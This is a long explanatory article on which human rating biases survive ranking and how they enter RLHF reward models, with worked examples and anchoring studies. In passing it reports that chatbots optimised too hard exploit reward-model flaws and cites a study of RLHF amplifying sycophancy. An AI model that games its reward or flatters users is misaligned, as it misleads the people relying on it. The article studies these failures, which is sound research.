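# Which biases in human judgment survive ranking, and which are removed by it

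## How ratings and rankings become a training signal

People who judge quality make systematic errors. They grade too harshly, let an irrelevant number influence their estimate, or overrate long answers. Developers now train AI systems on human judgments, so the systems can learn these errors. Developers can ask people to score items or to rank them from better to worse. Keeping only the order removes some of these errors but not others.

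Suppose somebody asks a chatbot why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Answer A explains in three sentences that starch in the bread recrystallises fastest a little above freezing, so the cold speeds up staling, and that the freezer is a better place for the loaf. Answer B runs to four paragraphs with headings and also recommends the freezer, but it attributes the staling to dry air in the fridge, which is mostly wrong. An annotator (a person, or a model used in place of one, who judges outputs to produce training or evaluation data) then has to evaluate the two answers.

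The annotator can give each answer a rating, a score on a fixed scale. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had people rate overall quality from 1 to 7 when they tested InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard. On that scale, A might get a 6 and B a 4. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator only picks the better answer, in this case A. In a full ranking, the annotator orders a larger set, such as A, B, C and D, from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues collected their training data this way, with four to nine answers in each set. Pairwise comparisons and full rankings are both order-based feedback, which records which answer is better but not by how much.

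In practice, ratings and rankings overlap. Many annotators mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better" or on an eight-step scale that rules out ties. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers mostly discard the strength and train only on which answer was preferred. Meta used the strength for its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Judges can also rate answers while seeing two side by side. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of chatbot answers in 47 languages, model judges scored answers more reliably when they saw two at once than when they saw one alone, even if the single answer came with graded examples.

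### From judgments to a reward model

Training a chatbot by trial and error takes far more judgments than people can supply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore use a limited set of human judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, which can then score any new output.

With ratings, the reward model can learn to predict the score directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) rescaled ratings from 1–7 to 0–1 and penalised the model for the squared difference between its prediction and the annotator's rating. A pairwise comparison is recorded as a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred that answer to the other, and both may be wrong. A full ranking is usually split into pairs, so four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. These pairs are not independent,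 because an annotator who misreads one of nine answers can spoil eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each question together.

To get from pairs to numbers, developers need an assumption about how hidden value produces choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives A a hidden value *a* and B a hidden value *b*, and makes the chance of preferring A a logistic function of the difference:

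$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

If A's value exceeds B's by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Fitting works backwards from the choices. The reward model, typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, scores both answers in a pair. The formula turns the gap into a probability, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the annotator's actual choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the annotator picked the other. Training adjusts the model to shrink the average penalty. Suppose 100 people compare A and B and 73 choose A. The gap that fits best is then about 1, although nobody said how much better A was. The size of the gap comes entirely from how often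 people disagree. (Few real pairs get 100 judgments, so the reward model has to pool what it can from similar pairs.)

Training can also use a full ranking without splitting it into pairs. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best answer in the set, then of the best answer that remains, and so on. If three answers have values 2, 1 and 0, the correct order has a probability of 67% for the first choice times 73% for the second, or about 49%. With two answers, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

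Only the differences between scores for answers to the same question affect the predicted choices. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of 105 and 104, and the added constant can vary by question. A 3 for an answer about bread and a 2 for an answer about tax law therefore do not show that the bread answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

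### What the reward model does next

In the reinforcement-learning step, the chatbot writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgment and a chatbot optimised too hard for its scores exploits its flaws.

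A simpler way to use a reward model is to select among finished answers. Bansal and colleagues had Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, write 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. This method, best-of-*n* sampling, depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on their size. In both cases, the reward model applies what it learned from a limited set of annotated examples to every answer it scores, so if annotators favored headings too much, the resulting chatbot will probably write more of them.

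Direct Preference Optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the chosen and rejected answers. Lambert describes RLHF in 2026 as one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. RLHF handles style and the subtler preferences that can't be checked automatically. Other models now supply much of the feedback, though leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

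### Noise and distortion

Annotators get tired, misread things and disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Much of this disagreement is noise, meaning random error that doesn't favor either answer, and it averages out over many judgments. If the true chance of choosing answer A is 73%, the share of A choices in a sample of 100 judgments will typically differ from that by about four percentage points, and in a sample of 10,000 by less than half a point.

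A distortion is a systematic, directional gap between a person's report and the quality or value it is meant to measure. Suppose A is really worth 1 more than B, but annotators overrate B by 1.5 because of its length and tidy headings. B then appears to lead by 0.5, and only 38% of annotators choose A. Collecting ten thousand judgments would estimate that 38% very precisely but would not reduce the distortion. Agreement among annotators doesn't rule out a distortion either, because a bias they all share makes them agree more.

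The standard formula allows for random error in people's choices but not for systematic bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought RLHF to deep learning, adds a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. That caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%, but these errors still favour neither answer. Many versions of the formula also multiply the gap in value between two answers by a "rationality" parameter. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) objects that a fixed value for this parameter treats every departure from true preference as uniform noise, while cognitive biases are systematic. Lowering the parameter moves the predicted probability towards 50%, but no positive value can make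 the worse answer the more likely choice. So when a bias leads most people to choose the worse answer, the fitted model will score that answer higher.

### What counts as the undistorted judgment

To call a judgment distorted, we need something to compare it with, ideally a known right answer. In the Linda problem, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues use test questions of this kind, including a set of 205 that covers eight biases.

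Human judgments that depart from the true reward can train a system better than judgments that follow it exactly. The true reward is available in computer games and robot simulations, so Christiano and colleagues could compare human choices with those of an artificial judge that always followed it. The human labels worked about as well or slightly worse on most of the games. But they worked significantly better on a simulated walking robot called Ant, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips in which it stood upright.

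When no right answer exists, researchers can deliberately create responses that differ in quality. Lambert gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must begin with the letter g. A model writes one poem with the rule in its instructions and one without, and researchers label the poems by how they were produced. The label identifies the poem that obeys the rule, but not necessarily the better poem, and an annotator who prefers the rule-breaker may have a reason.

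Ratings and rankings can also be checked against each other, without a measure of true quality. If A gets a higher rating than B, A should also win the pairwise comparison. Bansal and colleagues independently collected both kinds of judgment for the same answers, and in 500 human comparisons the two matched only 41% of the time, but most mismatches involved a tie under one method and a preference under the other. In 14% of the comparisons, A was ahead under one method and B under the other. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since a single annotator's pairwise choices agreed with the majority of three others only about 63% of the time.

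When ratings and comparisons disagree, it is also unclear which to believe, and testing models trained on each did not settle the question. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, used each to pick the best of 64 answers, and measured how often people preferred the picks to a reference model's answers. When people judged by pairwise comparison, selection by the comparison-trained model raised this win rate by 11.2 percentage points over no selection, and selection by the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. Each reward model did better than the other when people judged with the kind of data it was trained on, though the difference was small under ratings.

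Researchers disagree about what annotators are reporting. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences which bias obscures, while Lambert doubts that preferences are stable enough for that. Even a stable preference can be about something other than what the researcher supposes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall and the clip ends before the crash. In the other, it escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher reward, because only the scrape has lowered the reward so far, but the second shows better driving. An annotator who picks the second looks biased if the researcher assumes that people judge the reward collected during the clip, but sensible if the researcher assumes that they judge the quality of the driver's decisions.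 When Knox and colleagues collected real choices in a simple simulated world, the assumption about decision quality predicted them better. Some apparent biases may therefore come from the researcher's mistake about what annotators are judging.

### Why RLHF began with comparisons

Early work used comparisons for practical reasons. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each choice took three to five seconds, and 700 choices were enough to nearly match the results of training on the true reward in the robot tasks. The researchers wrote that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They observed this while running the project, but their reported experiment on the question used an artificial judge that made no errors. With that judge, comparisons worked much better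 than scores on the robot tasks, probably because rewards of very different sizes are hard to predict, and neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. The experiment shows that comparisons can be easier to fit, but not whether people make fewer mistakes with them.

The current view is more mixed. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, note that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, and that a few of them quickly separate good items from bad. But a thumbs-up means different things to different people. A comparison has a clear meaning but gives only relative information, and it is wasted on the two worst candidates. Goldberger and Rudi recommend starting with ratings and moving to comparisons once the contenders are known.

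Judgments can be easy to make and consistent but still distorted, as when an annotator always picks the longer answer. Ranking removes a distortion only if it leaves the order of the items unchanged. In the bread example, suppose a fair rating is 6 for A and 4 for B. A strict annotator who takes two points off everything reports 4 and 2, so A still wins. An annotator who adds three points to B for its length reports 6 and 7, so B wins. The remaining question is which known distortions change the order of two items and which change only their ratings.

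## Which distortions can cancel when only the order is kept

A short formula is enough to sort most distortions into those that ranking removes and those that it keeps. Suppose someone rates an item whose true value is *u*. Write the rating as

$$\text{rating} = f(u + b + g \cdot z)$$

Here *b* is the rater offset, a constant the rater adds to every item (negative for a harsh rater). *z* is the amount of some cue in the item, such as length, and *g* is how strongly that cue shifts the judgment. The function *f* turns the rater's overall impression into a number on their own scale. It can stretch some parts of the range and squeeze others, as long as a better impression always gets a higher number.

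Now let the same person rate two items. Item 1 gets the higher rating when

$$f(u_1 + b + g z_1) > f(u_2 + b + g z_2)$$

Since *f* gives the better impression the higher number, it can't change which side is larger, and we can remove it from both. The offset *b* then appears once on each side, so we can subtract it. What remains is

$$(u_1 - u_2) + g(z_1 - z_2) > 0$$

The order of two items depends on the true difference between them plus the effect of the cue. Harshness and uneven scales do not affect the order. The cue cancels only if both items contain the same amount of it, and it reverses the order when it favours the worse item by more than the true difference.

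Exam researchers have long relied on the fact that harshness cancels. In a research summary, the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment credits work from 1978 with the point that judges' personal standards "cancel out" in paired comparison. A severe judge who would give two essays the same low grade can still say which is better. The argument about *f* covers much odder scales. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) imagine two reviewers who use different scales. A 0.2 from the first means the same as a 0.1 from the second, but a 0.3 from the first means the same as a 0.9 from the second. Subtracting a constant from one reviewer's scores can't make these scales match. Even simple corrections can do harm when each reviewer scores only a few items. The program chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012 found that adjusting for reviewers did significant harm.

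### A worked example

Suppose answer A has a true value of 6 and answer B has a true value of 5. A harsh rater who takes two points off everything gives A a 4, and an unbiased rater gives B a 5. B ranks higher, although A is better. If the harsh rater compares both answers, A gets a 4 and B gets a 3, so A ranks higher.

We next add a length cue with a pull of 0.8. A is short (*z* = 1), B is long (*z* = 3) and C is in between (*z* = 2).

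| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Harsh rater | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Length cue | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Harsh rater and length cue | 4.8 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

B now beats A in every comparison, whether the rater is harsh or not. B is one point worse and two units longer, so any pull above 0.5 points per unit puts it first. With a pull of 0.4, A would stay ahead by 6.4 to 6.2. A cue can also distort a gap without changing the order. C comes last either way, but the cue widens B's lead over C from 2 points to 2.8.

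### Four classes of distortion

Rater offsets cancel when only the order is kept, so even large ones don't show up in any statistic about order. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models' scores for 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, with human scores on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human reference and the harshest 189 points below. Adding a constant to a model's scores wouldn't change their correlation with the human scores, so the correlation doesn't show these offsets. Harshness also varied with essay quality, so a single constant *b* is only an approximation.

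Harshness that varies with quality usually leaves the order unchanged, because the scores still increase with quality, as they do under any increasing transformation. If a judge takes two points off weak essays and one off strong ones, the strong ones still rank higher. The order changes only if the penalty grows faster than the quality. Suppose answer A deserves 6 points and answer B deserves 5. A judge who takes two points off A, perhaps for being ambitious, and nothing off B puts B first by 5 to 4. Asking that judge to rank the answers instead would give the same result.

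Biases from cues linked to an item survive ranking because the cues are present in every comparison that includes the item. The pull of a cue can differ between annotators. In the example, an annotator with a pull of 0.2 picks A and one with a pull of 0.8 picks B, so the share of B choices depends on which annotators are included.

The derivation also assumes that an item makes the same impression whatever appears beside it. But a one-page answer can look thorough next to a single line and thin next to ten pages. Because such effects depend on what else people see, comparison can create, change or remove them. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, one group rated how large the number 9 is on a scale of 1 to 10, and another group rated 221. The average rating was 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221. Birnbaum argued that people judged 9 against other one-digit numbers and 221 against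 other three-digit numbers. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, attribute the result to the 1–10 scale and the instructions instead. On either account, the mistake disappears when people see both numbers and have to say which is larger.

### When the cancellation holds

A rater's offset cancels only if the same person judges both items. With two raters, the difference between their offsets stays in the formula, which is how A lost 5 to 4 above. A pairwise comparison by one annotator meets this condition.

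When two items go to different raters, neither rater can rank them, but Wang and Shah prove that the scores still help to order them, whatever increasing scales the raters use. They assign the items to the raters at random, then pick the higher-scoring item with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores. In the example, the harsh rater gets A half the time, and B leads by 5 to 4. The other half of the time, the harsh rater gets B, and A leads by 6 to 3. Whenever the two assignments disagree like this, the correct order comes with the larger gap, so trusting larger gaps more gives better results than guessing. One of their suggested rules would be right 56% of the time here, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Discarding the scores therefore loses useful information even when nobody knows how the raters use the scale. Wang and Shah intend the method for careful work such as peer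 review, and note that hurried crowd workers may give scores that contradict their own rankings.

The judgments also have to come from the same sitting, because a person who is strict in the morning and generous after lunch has two offsets and counts as two raters. This is a problem when researchers reconstruct an order from ratings given at different times, but much less so when the rater compares the items directly.

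Finally, the scale must not produce ties. A generous rater who adds three points might want to give A a 9 and B an 8, but on a scale that ends at 7, both get a 7. Sorting the scores can't recover A's lead, though the rater could have said A was better if asked to compare them. Such ties may explain part of the gap between ratings and comparisons that Bansal and colleagues found, since most of their mismatches involved a tie under one method.

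### How distortions of scale return through choice frequencies

So far, we have assumed that judgments contain no random error. A reward model learns from many judgments that do contain it, and infers the size of the gap between items from how often people choose each one. The idea predates language models. In the exam research that *Paired comparison methods* (2007) describes, a script's place on the scale depends on the share of comparisons it won and on how good the competing scripts were. But a bias that changes how large a gap seems to people can also change how often they choose each item, and so distort the gap that is inferred.

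If *f* only describes how a person fills in numbers on a form, it doesn't affect comparisons. But some distortions change how much better an item feels before the person chooses, as loss aversion does by giving losses extra weight. The chance of choosing item 1 then depends on *f*(*u*₁) − *f*(*u*₂), so *f* does not cancel.

Suppose annotators barely notice differences among answers below 5, so that C feels like a 4.5 instead of a 3. A still feels like a 6 and B like a 5. An annotator who made no random errors would still rank the answers correctly. But with the random error that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, B beats C in 62% of comparisons instead of 88%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.5 between them instead of 2.

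Error-free choices would be less informative than noisy ones. A and B would each beat C every time, so the data would not show which lead was larger. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons can reveal the size of differences in reward, while perfect ones reveal only the order. Recovering the sizes requires unlimited data and errors that follow the assumed formula.

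Calculating how much better one answer is from how often people choose it requires a strong assumption about their errors. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, point out that nobody can verify the formula for this calculation in most applications. Under the standard version, an 88% choice rate means that one answer is worth 2 units more than the other. Under a variant in which the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to its value, the same rate means that it is worth about seven times as much. Choice rates can also measure how obvious a difference is instead of how important it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare an answer that fixes an obvious spelling mistake with one that replaces dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so the formula would treat the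 improvements as equally large.

### When the size of the gaps matters

The reward model's inflated score for C doesn't matter if the task is to pick the best answer to one question, because A still comes first. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues on these grounds that a reward model only has to get the order right, and that an ordinary classifier can do this too. This is correct for choosing among finished answers.

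Training a chatbot also involves trading gains on some questions against losses on others. Suppose two questions each have answers of the same quality as A, B and C, and a change in the chatbot improves one answer from B to A but worsens the other from B to C. The true gain is 1 and the true loss is 2, but under the learned reward the gain is 1 and the loss is 0.5, so training will favour the change. Whitfill and Slocum found such trades when they followed 100 test prompts during a run of Direct Preference Optimization. The fit to people's preferences improved overall but got worse on 27% of the prompts.

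A reward model can predict new comparisons well and still get such trades wrong. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies values that are a weighted sum of an item's features. A learner given error-free comparisons of randomly drawn pairs can efficiently learn to predict further choices, but in general it can't recover the weights. It can recover them if it is allowed to pick which pairs to ask about.

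Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only the order of answers can always find the best model. In their example, one model wins on two of three prompts with improvements worth 0.2 each, while the other wins on the third by correcting a medical error, which is worth 100, so counting wins selects the wrong model. To address this, they asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, partly because it was tested on the kind of data it was trained on.

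Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for unlimited, error-free comparisons. A chatbot has limited capacity and can't choose an ideal strategy for each question. Suppose one strategy narrowly wins on most questions but fails badly on the rest, while another comes a close second everywhere. The second may be better overall, but it loses most comparisons. In the worst case, the shortfall grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The researchers suspect that double-checking one's reasoning is like the second strategy, since it wastes time on easy problems but prevents errors on hard ones. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro act as the annotator and compare pairs of correct answers to 50 maths and reasoning questions. In each pair, one answer rechecked its own steps and the other was direct. Gemini chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases.

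A little information about size helps a lot. In the same framework, the shortfall stays within a constant factor if the number of scores is proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. Flagging especially bad answers might be enough in practice. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) deals with reward models that estimate both the average value of an answer and how much opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone can't separate these two quantities, but knowing how likely the answer is to clear each of two fixed thresholds is enough to separate them. However, flags and thresholds are absolute judgments, so they bring back the rater offsets that comparisons had removed.

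### Why more judgments don't remove a shared cue

In the example with the length cue, more judgments would only measure B's false lead more precisely, and the model's fit wouldn't reveal that the lead is false. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that when a shared taste for some format acts like bonus points added to each answer, a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the choices exactly by treating the bonus as reward. Annotators who value A at 6 and B at 5 but also care about length would make the same choices as annotators who value A at 6.8 and B at 7.4 and don't care about length. Researchers need some other kind of evidence to tell these groups apart.

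In a derivation by Sun and colleagues, each annotator has a biased impression of both answers and always picks the one that seems better, so annotators disagree only because their biases differ. If the differences in bias are scattered around zero in a particular bell-shaped pattern, the standard Bradley-Terry formula follows. A shared liking for length moves the centre of that pattern from zero to 1.6 in B's favour, and the formula treats the shift as a difference in quality. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws the same contrast for neural networks, which often tolerate many random labelling errors but learn errors that all point the same way. In the idealised case that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses, whether training pushes a chatbot towards agreeing with its users depends on whether annotators systematically favour agreement.

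Extra checks can create false confidence. Suppose a quality-control system assumes that each judge is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. If five judges confirm that B is better, the system's confidence rises from 50% to 99.6%. But if all five chose B because they like long answers, the last four judgments add almost no information. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that such a system can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

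### When the assumed model of the annotator is wrong

A shared cue does damage because the learner has a wrong theory of how people choose, and other wrong theories do damage too. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various irrational habits and had a learner infer their rewards. Some of the habits made inference easier when the learner's model accounted for them. Wrongly assuming that people made ordinary random errors did more harm than the habits did. For instance, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes normal foresight infers that the two rewards must be about equally good.

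Mistakes about the options available to a person can be just as misleading. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a person can't properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages, so they take the flashy one. A robot that misses this infers that the person values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the learner infers the opposite of the true reward.

Pooling people's choices can also produce a preference that none of them has. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) simulates one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. A model trained on their combined choices, as if they came from one person, learns to serve lukewarm coffee. Similarly, a language model trained on the choices of two simulated annotators, one who likes short sentences and one who likes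 long ones, writes many medium-length sentences.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority of annotators is right about every pair. In a case that Xing constructs, the best of three answers beats each of the others only 60% of the time, because its advantages are hard to spot. The middle answer beats the worst 88% of the time, because the worst one's flaws are obvious next to it. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the middle answer wins 128 times and the best answer 120 times, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks the middle answer first. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, contain more inconsistencies of the kind that uneven attention would produce than chance explains.

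The size of the error in an inferred reward depends on the kind of mistake in the model of the person. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if an adversary designs the bias to do so. They also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Under those assumptions, a more accurate model guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward, even if the model is still imperfect.

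## Harsh raters, uneven scales and anchoring

Ranking works best against distortions that come from the rater or the scale and affect every item alike. Harshness is the simplest case. Wang and Shah imagine a lenient reviewer who scores every paper between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one who scores every paper between 0 and 0.4. The lenient reviewer's lowest score is higher than the strict reviewer's highest, so a list sorted by score mostly reflects which reviewer each paper got. If each reviewer only ranks the papers they were assigned, this problem goes away.

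Some raters avoid the ends of the scale. Suppose an annotator halves every answer's distance from 4, the middle of a 1–7 scale. Answers A, B and C, with true values of 6, 5 and 3, would then get 5, 4.5 and 3.5. That keeps the order, but the form only accepts whole numbers. If the annotator rounds 4.5 up, A and B both get a 5. A direct comparison can still show that A is better, as it can with the generous rater whose scores reach the top of the scale.

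Uneven scale use also gives some people more influence when developers average the scores. Suppose two cautious annotators give A a 5 and B a 4, while a third, who uses the whole scale, gives A a 2 and B a 7. B has the higher average, by 5 to 4, but A wins the comparisons by two votes to one. Counting votes removes a distortion if the third annotator simply tends to give extreme scores, but it loses important information if that annotator was the only one who noticed a dangerous mistake in A.

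### Anchoring on an irrelevant number

Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. In the classic demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel with numbers from 0 to 100. They asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate it. People gave higher estimates when the wheel showed a higher number, although they could see that it was random.

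*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested whether anchors also affect what people will pay. The researchers showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Some answers led to real purchases, under rules designed to make honesty the best strategy. The table compares students whose digits were in the lowest and highest fifths.

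| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the lesser one. Ariely and colleagues call this "coherent arbitrariness" because the level of the prices is arbitrary but the differences between them make sense. But the order only makes sense within one person's answers. Students with low digits offered $16 for the keyboard, and students with high digits offered $26 for the trackball. If these had been the only prices collected, the trackball would have looked more valuable.

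The anchor acted more like a multiplier than a constant, since it added about $40 to offers for the keyboard and $11 to offers for the chocolates. Multiplying all of one person's prices by the same number leaves their order unchanged. But the ratios in the table differ, so products of similar value could still swap places. Students with low digits offered slightly more for the chocolates than for the average wine, while students with high digits offered much less for the chocolates. This reversal may be due to chance, since each fifth had only about 11 students. The order of the two wines stayed stable, but it was an easy one because the students knew which wine was supposed to be better.

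Further experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. The researchers asked some of the 132 participants whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would for 50 cents, and gave the rest no anchor. They then asked for the lowest payment each person would accept. People with the low anchor asked for 40 cents on average, and people with the high anchor asked for 60. The gap did not close over nine rounds, but everyone asked for more when the noise lasted longer, and the ratios between the prices for different durations were about the same in all groups.

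Early anchors had lasting effects. In another experiment, people heard three different noises, with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. For the last noise, people whose anchors had risen from 10 to 90 cents asked for 45 cents, while people whose anchors had fallen from 90 to 10 asked for 63. An anchor that sets the level for a whole session works like a rater offset, so it should cancel when people compare items within that session.

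People can agree with each other and still be influenced by an anchor they have all seen. In one experiment, students bid against each other in groups of six to eight, and everyone in a group had seen the same anchor. The bids within each group converged towards a level that depended on that anchor. The average payment per noise was 8 cents in the low-anchor groups and 59 cents in the high-anchor groups. Annotators who discuss their scores until they agree could settle on an arbitrary level in the same way.

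### When an anchor changes the order

Sorting a person's prices can give a different order from asking that person to rank the items directly. In one experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 90 students first turned three digits of their social security number into a price. Those with high numbers then asked for $5.76 on average to hear an annoying noise, and those with low numbers asked for $3.55. But when the students ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the anchor had no detectable effect on where they placed it.

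In the experiment with three noises, 44 people also chose between hearing a noise and having a finger squeezed in a vise. Of those who had started with the low anchor, 72% chose the noise, compared with 64% of those who had started with the high anchor. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

In a final experiment, an anchor did change people's choices. The researchers asked 59 people whether they would rather drink a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade or listen to the noise. Half were asked about one minute of noise and the others about three minutes. Everyone then made a series of choices between the drink and noises of different lengths. The one-minute group preferred the noise up to an average of 82 seconds, and the three-minute group up to 162 seconds. Given two minutes of noise, a typical person in the one-minute group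 would choose the drink, while a typical person in the three-minute group would choose the noise.

Every answer in that experiment was a pairwise comparison, but the anchor didn't cancel. It gave people an idea of how much noise one drink was worth, so it affected the two sides differently, as a cue present in only one of two items does. Anchors that differ between items should therefore also be able to change the order. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) gave each product its own anchor and still found that anchors moved the prices. An annotation tool that displays a suggested score beside each answer would also give each answer its own anchor. If A's suggested score is 3 and B's is 6, the annotator could rate B higher even if A is better.

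It isn't clear whether a direct choice between A and B would prevent anchoring. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports four anchoring studies with 898 participants in total. Anchoring vanished in the two studies that replaced the usual written number with a visual scale or a choice between two options. Since it also vanished with the visual scale, the act of choosing may not have removed it. People may copy an anchor less when they don't have to write a number.

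### Replications of the price experiments

Later researchers often found weaker effects on prices. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, ran similar experiments in a laboratory, using random computer-generated numbers as anchors. When 79 students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each of six products, the correlations between anchors and prices ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. The correlations for buying prices were all close to zero, and there was no detectable anchoring for simple lotteries. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that anchoring is real but small. A Swedish team, Bergman and colleagues, found significant anchoring for five of six products, but the effects were again smaller than in the original.

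Researchers have also disagreed about what counts as a failed replication. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment and reported that the original result did not replicate. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in a Data Colada blog post, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that the new results were "entirely consistent with the original".

Yoon and colleagues tried to explain the differences by running new experiments and pooling them with the earlier data. They found clear anchoring, with effects near the middle of the range in earlier studies, and no sign that publication bias had produced it. The effect did not clearly depend on whether the anchor came from a social security number or a computer, or on whether people took part in a classroom or a laboratory. Anchors worked better when they were prices people might plausibly pay. Anchoring on prices therefore seems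 to be real, but we should normally expect much less than a threefold difference. The evidence is stronger for factual questions, where a replication across 36 samples found larger effects than the original study.

Ariely and colleagues argue that people remember their first price and keep later ones consistent with it, so a sensible order can emerge without any fixed preference behind it. Dropping the numbers removes the arbitrary price level, but it doesn't show that the remaining order is what people really want.

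### Asking for a comparison instead of sorting scores

If harshness and anchors were the only problems with scores, developers could collect each person's scores and sort them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In each of seven tasks, with 100 people per task, some people gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, and others said which of two such numbers was larger. The researchers then converted the first group's numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

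| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, converted scores | Median time, comparison | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
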